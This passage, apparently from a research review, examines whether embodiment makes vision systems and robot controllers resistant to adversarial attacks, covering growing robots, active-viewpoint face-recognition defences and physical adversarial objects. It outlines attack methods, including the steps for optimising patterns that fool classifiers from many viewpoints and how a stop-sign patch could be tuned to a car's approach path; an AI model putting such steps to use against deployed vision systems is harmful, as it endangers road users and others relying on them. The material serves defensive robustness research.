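Another 21% of the agents reliably preferred the unfamiliar object, as a learner that relied on raw pixels would. This was an out-of-distribution test, but it shows that a learner can move freely, choose what to look at and still rely on surface resemblance.

To pass, an agent had to recognise the object and also prefer to be near it, so the 5% figure doesn't measure recognition alone. Most of the agents never developed the preference, and without it even an agent that recognised the object perfectly would have failed. The agents also had only two layers for processing images, which is few by later standards, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger network would learn from the same week.

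In a companion experiment, reported in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) trained image networks, without labels, on recordings of what an agent saw while moving through a virtual chamber. The networks had no control over the movement. Pak and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such networks can learn features of an object that hold across viewpoints, and conclude that image processing was probably not what limited their own agents. They suspect the limit was in the parts that handle memory, decisions and action.

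If this explanation is right, watching was enough to learn what the object looked like, and the acting learners did worse because learning to act was hard. The two experiments don't settle this, because the passive networks did not have to choose a wall. They are still evidence against the idea that controlling its own movement is what lets a learner recognize an object from a new view. The agents had a body in training, so the chicks' advantage must come from something else that the agents lacked.

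### A system designed around movement

The comparisons so far used conventional networks and changed how they got their data. Leadholm, Clay and others at the Thousand Brains Project, a research group in California, argue that the network has to change as well. Their paper *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) describes Monty, a system based on a theory of the brain's cortex. Monty recognises household objects by moving a small sensor over them.

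At each step, the sensor records the colour and depth of only a small patch of surface. Monty works out where the patch is, which way it faces and how it curves, and during learning it stores these as a point on a three-dimensional map of the object. For most of the experiments, it learned each object in 14 orientations, and the researchers told it which object and orientation it was seeing.

To recognise an object, Monty keeps a large set of guesses about which object it is touching, how the object is turned and where on it the sensor sits. If the sensor moves two centimetres to the left, the guess "the handle of an upright mug" predicts a particular surface at the new spot. The guess gains evidence if the surface matches and loses evidence if its shape is wrong. Monty answers when one guess is far enough ahead of the rest, or when the steps run out.

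Leadholm and colleagues report that this makes Monty generalise well, including to orientations that were not in its training, and that it has an "innate tolerance to noise". These claims concern unfamiliar conditions and random disturbance. Monty differs from a standard image network in its maps, learning rule and depth sensor as well as its movement, so its results can't show how much the movement contributes.

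Under Monty's scoring rule, a mismatch in shape can lower a guess's score, but a mismatch in colour cannot. An adversarial sticker on a mug changes its colour but barely changes the depth readings, so it could add evidence for a wrong object, but the mug's shape would still count against that object at almost every step. An attacker who could falsify the depth readings would be a much greater threat, especially if they knew how the sensor would move.

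If Monty did resist stickers, it would be mainly because of the depth sensor and the rule that puts shape before colour. A system with a ring of fixed depth cameras could use the same rule without moving. Movement is useful because it lets Monty work with one small sensor, but needing fewer sensors doesn't by itself make a system more robust.

### The missing attack

Nobody seems to have published the decisive test, which would be to run the same adaptive attack on two matched learners, only one of which had learned by acting.

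Clay and colleagues' networks would be an easy place to start, since the researchers published the trained models and the labelled test pictures. All three networks take the same pictures as input, and each picture has 84,672 values, so an attack can combine many small changes.

The method for reading off objects treats each unit as either active or inactive, so a standard attack on the final answer would have no usable gradient. A better attack would target the units' activity, altering a picture of a door so that the activity moves towards the pattern a key produces.

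If the training view is right, all three networks should fail about equally badly. If the agent's network kept working well while the other two failed badly, that would be the first direct evidence that having a body during training makes a network harder to fool. The next step would be to test whether the agent's sparse code explains the result, since engineers can train a network to keep most of its units inactive without letting it act.

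## Training with a body that changes

None of those learners changed form while learning, so none tested the claim in Bongard's keynote that physical change is what prepares a system for attack. The reasoning is that a robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, can come to depend on the readings a fixed body produces, which are much the same every time it swings its left leg. If the legs lengthen during training, the same command produces different readings, and a controller that copes with only one set fails. One that keeps working through every stage may also cope when something else changes the readings, such as a push or a worn joint.

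Roboticists already do something similar in domain randomisation, where a simulator randomly changes friction, mass, motor strength and other properties during training so that the controller tolerates the simulator's errors when it moves to a real machine. Growth also makes one controller work under many conditions, but the body passes through intermediate forms in order, often while the robot is moving, and ends at one adult form. If these differences don't matter, growth is one more way to vary the training data, which the training view already recommends.

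### Robots that grow legs

In his 2011 experiment, Bongard evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to reach a light 20 metres away. An evolutionary program started with 400 random neural networks, discarded poor ones and altered copies of the rest. At first, each robot began every run with a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as it moved, standing upright only at the end. Once a controller reached the light, the program limited the growth to the first two-thirds of the run, and later to the first third. In the last phase, the robot had its full legs from the start. The final controllers therefore drove the same adult body as controllers evolved without any growth.

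Bongard compared this method with four others. In one, the body never changed. In another, it changed between phases but not during a run. The other two gave the robots legs from the start and changed only the angle of the legs. Testing all five methods on a four-legged and a six-legged robot, with five positions of the light and 100 repeats of each combination, took 5,000 trials.

The six-legged robots that grew found a successful gait faster than those with a fixed body at all five positions, and the four-legged robots that grew did so at the hardest position. Robots whose bodies changed only between phases were slower than those whose bodies never changed, because each new phase suddenly gave their controllers unfamiliar readings. Training with several bodies therefore helped only when the change was gradual.

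To measure robustness, Bongard ran each successful controller another 100 times in its adult body with small random disturbances, and recorded how much the distance it travelled fell. Controllers whose ancestors had grown legs lost less distance. He conjectures that this was because they had coped with a wider range of relationships between commands and readings. But he also noticed that these robots still drove themselves forward mainly with the spine, as their legless ancestors had, and apparently used their legs for balance. That gait may be steadier, in which case the robustness would come from the gait and would be weak evidence of a general tolerance of odd readings. He did not compare growth with bodies drawn at random, so the experiment can't show whether growth does better than domain randomisation.

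### Soft robots that stiffen under stress

In *Interoceptive robustness through environment-mediated morphological development*, Kriegman, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2018) give adversarial inputs as one motive for their work, citing them as a sign of how brittle AI systems are. They evolved simulated soft robots made of one-centimetre cubes that swell and shrink five times a second. Soft cubes move well but sag under weight, while the stiffest hold weight but can't move by themselves.

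Evolution set each robot's shape, the starting stiffness of every cube and the timing of its movements. In one kind of robot, stiffness stayed fixed. In a second kind, each cube grew stiffer or softer during the robot's life in response to mechanical stress, and in a third it did so in response to pressure. The researchers ran 20 evolutionary trials for each kind, with 24 robots evolving over 5,000 generations. The best robots of the three kinds did not differ significantly in how far they travelled.

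The researchers then switched off the stiffness changes in each trial's best robot and gave every cube a random stiffness, anywhere from very soft to as hard as plastic. For each of ten random draws, they divided the distance the robot covered by the distance it had covered before. Robots that had responded to stress kept significantly more of their performance than robots with fixed stiffness (P < 0.01). The researchers found no such advantage for robots that had responded to pressure.

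Kriegman and colleagues suspect that stress helped because it spread through the whole body, whereas pressure was concentrated in small areas. If so, the kind of change a body undergoes matters a great deal, and advocates would have to say before a test which changes should help.

These robots also had no sensors that could be fooled. Their cubes moved to a fixed rhythm, and once the stiffness changes were turned off, nothing in the surroundings affected the commands. Their robustness came from their shape and rhythm. *How morphological development can guide evolution* describes a similar effect in robots that roll, whose shapes mostly work whatever the timing of their movements. In robots that trot, body and timing depend on each other so closely that altering one tends to spoil the other. A shape that works under almost any control is valuable, but an image classifier has nothing equivalent.

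Kriegman and colleagues later make a different argument about attacks, that a robot which keeps changing its strategy is harder to fool "with a static adversarial example". This applies to a body that is still changing during the attack, but their test had switched the changes off. It also doesn't cover the most dangerous attacker, one who adapts to the changes. Zhang and colleagues broke the defence that copied eye movements partly by averaging over its random changes, and someone who knew how a robot's body varied could try the same. Kriegman and colleagues add that their ideas apply equally to systems without bodies, such as a network that adds and removes neurons as it learns.

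### One controller for many bodies

Later work mostly replaced a single growing body with a large collection of different ones. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) trained one network to steer simulated robots made of springs and weights towards a light over rough ground. They used more than 10 million randomly generated bodies, each only once. The robots did not move before training, and afterwards they covered about 70% of the distance on average. Because every batch contained new bodies, that figure measures performance on unseen bodies, though they came from the same generator.

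The researchers also tested the controller on a fresh set of 8,192 bodies, with fixed combinations of terrain and light. Some bodies did much better than others, and a few failed. The controller had settled on a kangaroo-like hop, which differed from the gaits that evolve for individual bodies. As with the spine-driven gait in Bongard's robots, varying the bodies seems to have favoured a way of moving that suits most of them.

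Such generality can lower performance on a robot's standard body. In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2023) evolved controllers on between 1 and 64 versions of a robot. For a simulated four-legged walker, the number of body variants that the controllers handled well rose from 14 to 112, although the method sometimes had to divide the bodies among two or more controllers. For a two-legged walker, the average score on its standard body fell from 2,420 to 843. Adversarial training likewise lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

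The order of the bodies mattered too. In the two tasks where Triebold and Yaman compared schedules, introducing the variants in small, regular steps worked better than random order, and a random walk with large steps worked worst. This supports Bongard's emphasis on gradual change, but a training program can arrange gradual change without a growing body. Bohlinger and Peters (2025) do this in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*. They start with 50 robot designs and vary them more as performance improves, producing up to 10 million bodies in one run. Their controller then worked on real robots that were not used in training.

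*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tested how the number of training bodies affects performance on unseen ones. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots, and kept a fifth of them for testing. Within each class, going from 5% of the training bodies to all of them could double the reward on unseen bodies. The gains levelled off at around 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids. Adding bodies also helped more than adding data from a few bodies. The best controller got a real four-legged robot to walk with a steady limp that compensated for a right rear knee that had lost 20% of its range.

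To build this controller, the researchers first trained a separate expert for each robot, then trained a single network to imitate recordings of the experts. That network generalised even though it had never acted during its own training. Each expert had only one body, so the variety that helped was in the dataset. The training view predicts this result, which also suggests that the bodies need not change physically, since simulated variation was enough for a real robot with a restricted knee.

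### Working out which body it has

A controller can deal with an unfamiliar body by finding movements that suit nearly all bodies, or by working out which body it has and adjusting. Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis (2022), in *DMAP*, varied the length and thickness of simulated robots' parts at random and tested the controllers on 100 unseen bodies at each level of variation. When the changes were at most 10%, a controller that sensed only its current posture and movement did about as well as one that also received the body's exact measurements. At 30% and 50%, the controller without the measurements did worse. A third controller, which inferred the body's form from the previous half-second of movement, did nearly as well as the one given the measurements.

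The strongest results come from giving the controller a longer memory. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a network with up to 18 seconds of memory on randomly generated two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots. They tested it in simulation on ten existing robot designs it had not trained on. It averaged 0.96 on a 0-to-1 scale of progress towards a goal, compared with 0.99 for controllers trained on each particular robot. A network with a different kind of memory, trained on the same bodies, scored 0.37, so training on varied bodies was not enough without a suitable network design.

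The same controller kept a real robot walking on three legs after the researchers locked one of its knees. When they locked a robot's wheels, it began to step instead. Neither fault had occurred in training. These results depend on accurate sensors, because the controller infers what body it has from how its joints respond. An attacker who could falsify the joint readings might make it choose movements for a body it doesn't have. Liu and colleagues tested damage and heavy disturbances but report no test of such an attack.

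### From random damage to a chosen attack

Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) come closest to testing an adversary who acts on the body, in *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*. They trained three simulated robots to walk, each in one standard body, and then searched for small changes in shape that would make them fall. They started with random changes of up to 5% to the length of every part. They then scored each altered body over 50 walks, combined the changes that did the most harm, and repeated this for 100 rounds.

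With their bodies altered, the two-legged robot Walker2d lost 82% of its reward and the four-legged Ant lost 60%. The humanoid was already vulnerable to changes of 1%. Azakami and colleagues compared the altered bodies with the original but not with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the search. The changes do seem targeted, though. Walker2d's right thigh and lower leg became nearly 5% longer and the left ones about 4% to 5% shorter, which threw the robot off balance.

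Random variation would rarely produce such a lopsided body. If each length varies independently and evenly between −5% and +5%, the chance that a given segment is off by at least 3.8% in a given direction is 1.2/10, or 0.12. For all four leg segments it is 0.12⁴, about 1 in 4,800. A test on 100 random bodies would almost certainly miss this pattern, but a training run with 10 million bodies would include about 2,000 examples of it. Large-scale random training can reach Walker2d's worst cases because only seven lengths vary, but this isn't feasible for the thousands of values in a picture.

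Training across many bodies might therefore protect a robot against a change to its body chosen by an attacker. Work on other physical disturbances also gives this some support. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a four-legged robot's controller trained with random disturbances withstood learned attacks better than one trained without them, and further training against the attacks improved it again. *Keep on Going* (2025) found that adversarial training was more effective for humanoid robots than training with random disturbances when both kinds of disturbance had the same limits.

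However, protection against one kind of disturbance may not extend to another. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022), a search for harmful changes to the motors' torque defeated the Ant robot but not the humanoid, although the humanoid was highly vulnerable to small changes in its shape. Expecting protection against damaged legs to extend to doctored images is a much larger step. Growing taller changes the height and sway of a robot's camera, but it is no more likely than handling objects to produce the pixel changes used in an attack.

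Nobody appears to have published an attack on a controller that trained in a changing body or in many bodies. A fair test of Bongard's claim needs two matched controllers, one trained in a body that grew and one trained in a body that never changed. Researchers could run Azakami and colleagues' search on both, and on a third controller trained on the same range of bodies in random order. A second attack should alter the sensor readings. Strgar and Kriegman's simulator would suit this because it can compute gradients through the physics and its robots have up to 245 light sensors.

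If Bongard is right, a controller trained in a growing body should resist attacks on its body and on its sensor readings better than one trained on random bodies. If the training view is right, the two should do about equally well when the attacker changes the body, as long as both trained on enough variety, and both should have little protection when the attacker changes the readings.

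## Moving to take a second look

A body might also help a system whose training gave it no protection. If the system can move before it answers, it can check a doubtful reading against one taken from another position.

### Five looks instead of one

Suppose a delivery robot must read a sign as "stop" or "go", and someone has stuck an adversarial patch on it. From any one position, the patch makes the robot's vision network give the wrong answer 30% of the time. The robot looks from five positions and goes with the majority, so the attack succeeds only if the patch works from at least three of them. If errors at different positions are independent, the chance that the patch works from exactly three is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2%, because there are ten ways to pick three positions out of five. Exactly four adds 2.8% and all five add 0.2%, so the attack success rate falls from 30% to about 16%.

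Independence here means that the patch's success from one position makes its success from another no more likely. If the patch instead works from every position or from none, all five looks give the same result and the rate stays at 30%. Voting increases the error rate once the patch works more than half the time. At 60% per look, the majority of five independent looks is wrong about 68% of the time.

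| How the patch behaves | One look | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 30% of the time, independently | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| Works from everywhere on 30% of signs, never on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Works from everywhere on 20% of signs, and 12.5% of the time, independently, on the rest | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Works 60% of the time, independently | 60% | 68% | 79% |

Real errors are probably a mixture of shared and independent ones. Extra looks quickly remove the independent errors, but they can't bring the error rate below 20%, because the patch works from every viewpoint on 20% of signs.

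The linear classifier described earlier shows why a change of position might make errors independent. The attacker matched the change in each pixel to that pixel's weight. If the camera moves slightly, the pattern falls on different pixels, which have different weights. Where neighbouring weights are unrelated, the changes mostly cancel, and the effect shrinks from 0.96 towards the 0.017 of a random pattern. Real networks respond similarly to a picture and a slightly shifted copy, so an attack on them loses less of its effect. The argument also assumes that the attacker prepared for only one view.

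### Patterns that work from every side

In 2017, researchers disagreed about how well changing viewing conditions protect real machines from adversarial pictures. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites tests by Luo and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues in which pictures made in the usual way often stopped working after small changes, such as a new angle or different lighting. These results suggested that real-world systems might not be at risk. A moving car would seem especially safe, since its distance and angle to a doctored sign change from frame to frame.

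Athalye and colleagues replied with an attack that prepares for many views at once. The usual attack looks for an altered input x′ that makes the classifier as confident as possible in the attacker's chosen label z. Theirs looks for one that does so on average over a whole set of views:

maximise E [ log P(z | t(x′)) ], while keeping E [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε.

Here x is the object's original colouring and t is one way of seeing it, such as from the left, at two metres, in dim light. T is the set of views the attacker expects, and both averages run over views drawn from T. P is the classifier's confidence, d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the perturbation budget. The budget applies to what the camera sees, not to the paint on the object. In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with a penalty for visible change. For a three-dimensional object, the attack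 repeats these steps:

1. Draw 40 random views, varying the object's position and rotation, the camera distance, the lighting and the background colour.
2. Render the object in each view.
3. For each rendering, calculate how a change in every part of the object's colouring would affect the classifier's confidence in z, minus the penalty.
4. Average the results and adjust the colouring in the direction that helps most.
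5. Replace at least eight of the views with new ones and start again.

An attacker can make a classifier err from several positions by choosing the pattern with the highest average effect across them. Suppose the classifier changes its answer when a pattern adds 3 points to the wrong label's score. One pattern adds 10 points from the front and nothing from four other positions, while another adds 4 points from all five. An attacker who considers only the front would choose the first, which a robot can defeat by taking five looks. An attacker who averages over the five positions would choose the second, because it adds 4 points on average while the first adds 2, and it changes the classifier's answer from every position.

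Athalye and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3, which Alcorn and colleagues had confused with strange poses. They altered 1,000 photographs to make the classifier give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested each under 1,000 random changes of size, angle, position, brightness and noise. The classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They also recoloured 3D models of ten objects, aiming for 20 random labels per object. Across 100 random views of each of the 200 resulting models, the classifier gave the attacker's label 83.4% of the time and the right one 1.1% of the time. If each view independently had an 83.4% chance of producing the attacker's label, a majority of five views would produce it about 96% of the time, so voting would help the attacker.

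The results varied widely, and some of the 200 objects fooled the classifier from far fewer positions than average. An attack that works from all sides also seems to require a more visible change. By the researchers' measure, the average visible change per pixel was about 100 times as large for the 3D objects as for the flat photographs, although the two tests differed in other ways too.

To make the attack work on a physical object, the researchers added camera noise, lighting effects and the printer's colour errors to the set of views, then 3D-printed a turtle. They had randomly chosen "rifle" as the target label. The classifier consistently called the printed turtle a rifle from randomly sampled poses, but recognised an unaltered print as a turtle nearly every time.

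The turtle shows that a change of viewpoint is not enough by itself to keep a system from being fooled. Because Inception-v3 classified each picture separately, the result does not show whether a system that chooses its viewpoints and learns to combine them would also be fooled.

### A camera that chooses its next view

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, built such a system. Their main test is face recognition, in which a program decides whether two pictures show the same person. The attacker wears glasses printed with an adversarial pattern. In an impersonation attack, the wearer tries to pass as a specific person, and in a dodging attack, tries not to match their own photograph. The camera, faces and glasses are all simulated with a program that generates three-dimensional faces.

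The system takes four pictures and repeats the same steps for each:

1. A face-recognition network turns the picture into a list of 512 numbers. The network learned from ordinary photographs, and Wu and colleagues keep its weights frozen.
2. A perception model combines these numbers with those from the earlier pictures into a single description of the face, which serves as the system's current belief.
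3. A movement policy uses the belief to choose how far to turn the view, by up to about 20 degrees sideways and 14 degrees up or down.

Wu and colleagues justify the movement policy with information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and answers with chances of 90% and 10% have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so a look that moves the system from the first state to the second removes 0.53 bits. The ideal policy picks the movement whose next picture removes the most:

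π* = argmax [ H(y | b) − H(y | b, o) ],

where H is entropy, y is the right answer, b is the belief before the look and o is the new picture. Wu and colleagues prove that minimising a common training loss, which rewards matching each scene to its own label instead of another scene's, pushes the policy towards this ideal. With unlimited data and a large enough network, it would get there.

The proof gives a good reason to look where the next picture will be most informative, but whether doing so stops an attacker has to be tested in experiments. A patch can make a system confident of a wrong answer, leaving little uncertainty for another look to remove. The proof also covers scenes like those in training, not patches designed afterwards to mislead the finished system. And for faces, Wu and colleagues used a simpler loss than the one in the proof.

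Training has two stages. The perception model first learns from pictures taken after random turns. It then trains together with the policy, inside a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the camera's turn would change the final error. In both stages, 40% of the training data carry a patch, which is a rectangle of random noise rather than an attack. Using noise removes the need to compute an attack at every step and avoids tying the defence to one kind of attacker.

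Wu and colleagues argue that an endless supply of random patches would eventually include every adversarial one. That is true, but no possible amount of training would include enough patches for it to matter. A patch that covers 8% of a 112-by-112-pixel colour picture has about 3,000 values. The chance that a random patch matches a given patch even in which values are above or below the midpoint is roughly 1 in 10^900. Training on random patches can still teach the system to rely less on whatever the glasses show, and that may be useful enough.

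### Looking for longer

The same group later found that the policy often returns to positions it has already visited, because it picks whichever single look seems best next. It also needs a simulator that can calculate the effect of each turn, which few realistic simulators can do. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a successor, Rein-EAD, by reinforcement learning, which needs only trial and error. Rein-EAD takes up to 16 pictures instead of four.

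After each look, the policy earns a reward equal to the fall in its prediction error. Suppose the error goes from 2.0 to 1.4, up to 1.6 and then down to 0.4. The rewards are 0.6, −0.2 and 1.2, which add up to 1.6, the same as the total fall from 2.0 to 0.4. A turn that briefly raises the error therefore doesn't reduce the total reward if it leads to a better view. In the real calculation, later rewards count slightly less.

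Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy only for reducing uncertainty, without reference to the right answer. An attack using glasses designed for many viewpoints then succeeded against 11.42% of faces, compared with 7.37% for the standard version. They suspect that the policy had learned to seek confident answers whether or not they were correct. The difference is only about four pairs of faces out of about 100, but this is the weakness one would expect from the entropy argument.

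Rein-EAD replaces the random noise with real attacks. Before training starts, the researchers compute about 50,000 patches that fool the frozen vision network. They still describe the method as independent of any particular attacker because they do not update the patches as the system learns. But training on these patches is close to adversarial training, so Rein-EAD's results cannot be credited to movement alone.

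### Attacks that allow for the movement

The table gives attack success rates for glasses that cover 8% of the picture. The viewpoint attack optimises the glasses over angles of up to 15 degrees. The worst-case columns give the highest rate among a wider set of attacks, including adaptive ones. Patch removal with attack training is a version of PatchZero, a defence that looks for a patch in a single picture and blanks it out, trained on attacks.

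| System | Accuracy without attack | Viewpoint attack: impersonation | Viewpoint attack: dodging | Worst case: impersonation | Worst case: dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.86% | 89% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch removal with attack training | 85.85% | 27.34% | 20.41% | 98.99% | 98.00% |
| Embodied Active Defense | 90.45% | 7.21% | 13.68% | 9.38% | 22.11% |
| Rein-EAD | 89.03% | 7.37% | 13.54% | 7.37% | 14.43% |

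(Other tables in both papers swap the undefended figures of 89% and 98%, so it isn't certain which belongs to which attack.)

Both moving systems did far better than the defences that judge one picture, and they lost no accuracy on ordinary faces. Yang and colleagues limited the camera's turns to stop it "cheating" by moving to an angle that hides the glasses, which makes the comparison fairer.

There were four adaptive attacks. The first optimised the glasses over random camera movements across the full permitted range, so that they would work whatever movements the policy chose. The second tried to corrupt the belief. The third tried to make the policy keep the camera still, which is possible only against a system that moves. The fourth followed the exact gradient through all four looks. Against the 2024 system, the random-movement attack was the strongest for dodging, at 22.11%, and the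 attack meant to keep the camera still was the strongest for impersonation, at 9.38%.

Some results suggest that these attacks could be improved. The exact gradient gives an attacker better information than an average over random movements, but the attack using it succeeded less often, at 15.79% for dodging. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradient vanished or exploded along the way, which would reflect a weakness in the attack more than strength in the defence. Against Rein-EAD, the attack over random movements succeeded 4.21% of the time for impersonation, compared with 7.37% for the ordinary viewpoint attack, although it uses more knowledge of the system and should do at least as well. Yang and colleagues could not run the exact-gradient attack on the 16-look version because it needed too much memory.

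The attacks ran for 150 steps and averaged over 10 sampled views at each step. Zhang and colleagues needed 500 steps and heavier averaging to break the defence that copied eye movements. A stronger attack might therefore raise the rates in the table considerably.

When larger glasses covered 12% of the picture, the viewpoint attack on dodging succeeded 34.84% of the time against the 2024 system and 34.02% of the time against Rein-EAD. It succeeded slightly less often against patch removal with attack training, at 30.61%.

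### What the movement contributes

Wu and colleagues also built their system up one part at a time, and Yang and colleagues continued the series. The table gives success rates for impersonation. The single-view attack does not account for a change of angle.

| System | Single-view attack | Viewpoint attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, no defence | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Random turns, ordinary network, pooled views | 4.17% | 76.77% | 76.77% |
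| Random turns, trained perception model | 18.13% | 30.77% | 31.13% |
| Learned turns | 3.09% | 11.34% | 15.63% |
| Learned turns, trained on random-noise patches | 4.12% | 7.21% | 8.33% |
| Rein-EAD's 16 looks, before adding patches | 2.12% | 12.77% | 6.38% |
| Rein-EAD with computed patches | 2.10% | 7.37% | 4.21% |

Random turns correct independent errors much better than shared ones. Pooling a few views cut the success rate of the single-view attack from 100% to about 4% with no special training, but the viewpoint attack still succeeded almost 77% of the time. An engineer who tested a moving camera only against ordinary patches would wrongly conclude that moving solves the problem.

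The adaptive attack's success rate fell from 98% to 8.33% over the first five rows, a drop of almost 90 points. Random extra views account for 21 of those points, training the perception model to combine views for 46, choosing where to turn for between 15 and 16, and training on random patches for 7. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. Patch training might have contributed more if it had come first, when the success rate was still high.

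The largest gain therefore came from learning to combine several views, which depends on training but also requires several views to train on. At that stage the perception model had seen no patches and the camera turned at random. Learning to combine views also introduced a weakness, because the trained model did worse than simple pooling against the single-view attack, at about 18% compared with 4%. Replacing the random turns with learned ones removed this weakness.

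The face-recognition network had learned from photographs and stayed frozen throughout, so none of this gain comes from a vision network that learned by acting. Any weakness the network had on a single picture remained. The body helped by supplying more pictures, which a ring of fixed cameras could also do, as with Monty. Only the gain from learned turns depends on choosing a view, and a ring that already included the best views might match even that.

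Training on patches without extra views did much worse. Several of the defences that judge one picture had trained on attacks, and adaptive attacks still defeated them more than half the time, though these defences had different designs. The evidence lacks a test of the same perception model, trained on the same patches, with either a still camera or a surrounding set of fixed cameras. That test would show directly how much patch training achieves without movement.

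### Objects and vehicles

Faces restrict how far the camera can usefully move, but other objects do not. Yang and colleagues tested Rein-EAD on 1,192 scanned objects in 176 categories. The camera could move from one side of an object to the other and up to directly overhead. The patch covered 20% of the area around the object as seen from the front. Attacks that ignored the system's defences succeeded about 2% to 4% of the time. An adaptive attack succeeded 28.96% of the time, compared with 45.08% against the best single-picture defence.

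A camera with that much freedom can look at an object from a side that has no patch, or from an angle where the patch is almost edge-on. This is probably the advantage of having a body that most people have in mind. An attacker can remove it by covering the whole object, as Athalye and colleagues did with the turtle. In the tests of both moving systems, the patches covered only part of the scene.

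Wu and colleagues also tested their defence on object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a picture. They used 360 street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, with adversarial patches on billboards that could make the detector miss a nearby vehicle. Without a defence, the detector's score for finding objects and placing boxes, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2 under three attacks. The moving system scored 39.3 to 39.5, recovering about half of the loss. A defence that only smooths out busy areas in a single picture scored 36.4 to 37.8, between 1.5 and 3.1 points below the moving system.

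Rein-EAD did much better on a different test, in the CARLA simulator. The patch was on the side of a vehicle, and the test used all 41 of the simulator's vehicle models. A standard detector scored 80.97 without an attack and between 28 and 39 under four attacks, all of which took changes of viewpoint into account. Rein-EAD scored between 81.97 and 82.86 under the attacks, almost the same as without one. Patch removal with attack training scored above 75 against three of the attacks but only 40.51 against the fourth, a camouflage pattern that blends into the surroundings, presumably because there was no obvious patch to find.

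Such a complete recovery may mean that the camera found a side of the vehicle without the patch. The four attacks also targeted the detector, and none was designed around the way Rein-EAD moves or combines its views. On faces and scanned objects, the system did worse against attacks that took the defence into account, so the detection scores probably overstate how well it would withstand an informed attacker.

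### A sign seen from a moving car

Although CARLA is a driving simulator, these tests measured only a detector, not whether a car stopped at a sign or hit something. The camera in both systems stays at a fixed distance and changes only its horizontal and vertical angle. By contrast, a car approaching a sign constantly changes its distance, but its angle changes little until it is close, and it can't drive around the sign for a better view.

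A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If its camera takes 30 pictures a second and first picks out a sign 60 metres away, it has about 130 pictures by the time it reaches the sign. But the car moves less than half a metre between pictures, so neighbouring pictures are nearly identical and a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The car therefore gets far fewer than 130 independent looks at the sign.

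The attack also has to work before the car starts braking, while the sign is still small in the picture and the patch covers few pixels. A car slowing gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 32 metres to stop. One of the attacks in Wu and colleagues' CARLA test was designed to work at distances of 1 to 25 metres. If it failed beyond 25 metres, a car that had recognised the sign further out would already be braking when the attack began to work.

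The result then depends on how the rest of the system combines the detector's outputs. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign in 60% of looks, and the system takes five independent looks. If it follows the majority, it misses the sign about 68% of the time. If it treats a single detection as enough, it misses the sign only when all five looks fail, which happens about 8% of the time. But this second rule also makes the system easier to fool with a fake sign. A pattern that looks like a stop sign in only 30% of looks would be detected at least once in five looks about 83% of the time, and the car would brake unnecessarily. Under the majority rule, that pattern would succeed about 16% of the time.

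An attack's success rate against the detector can therefore overstate or understate its effect on what the car does. A test of the whole system has to include the car's memory, its rule for accepting a sign and its brakes, and let the attacker prepare for them. That preparation is easier than it was for the turtle, which had to be classified as a rifle from all sides. Most cars approach a given sign along nearly the same path, so the attacker needs a pattern that works only along that path.

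## Attacks on agents that navigate and walk

Wu and colleagues' face-recognition cameras moved to check what they saw. Most robots move for other reasons, such as reaching a place or staying upright. The argument for bodies would be much stronger if moving for these ordinary reasons also made robots hard to fool. Many of the attacked agents were trained by reinforcement learning, so they had a body in training as well as in use. Nearly all of the attacks took place in simulation.

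### Recovering from an error, or making it worse

An image classifier makes a single prediction, but an agent that acts works in a closed loop, where each action changes what it observes next and that observation shapes the next action. The loop can help the agent recover from an error. For example, if it turns left by mistake, it may see a wall and turn back. But the wrong turn may also lead somewhere unlike anything in training, where the agent makes more mistakes.

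Which effect is larger depends on how often the agent misreads its surroundings once it is off its route. Suppose a robot misreads 10% of the views along its route, and each misreading takes it off the route. Once it is off the route, each correct reading brings it back. If it also misreads 10% of views off the route, it spends 10% of its time off the route. If the unfamiliar surroundings raise that error rate to 90%, it spends half its time off the route. In general, the share of time spent off the route is p / (p + 1 − q), where p is the error rate on the route and q is the error rate off it.

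An attacker can try to raise either rate. Some errors also end the loop, because an agent that stops in the wrong place or falls over gets no further chance to correct itself.

### A humanoid robot's camera

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) attacked the object recognition of iCub, a humanoid research robot, in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* A person shows iCub an object and names it, and corrects the robot when it later gets the name wrong. This teaching changes only the last stage of iCub's vision, a simple classifier. A deep network already trained on ImageNet photographs turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, and the classifier sorts pictures by those numbers.

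The researchers altered pictures that iCub had taken of 28 household objects. Accuracy fell as they allowed larger changes, and changes that people could barely see were enough to cause errors. They then compared random and adversarial changes of the same total size. The random changes moved the 4,096 numbers that the network computes from each picture by an average distance of 0.022, and the adversarial ones moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far. The weakness was therefore largely in this network, which had learned from photographs and did not change with iCub's own experience.

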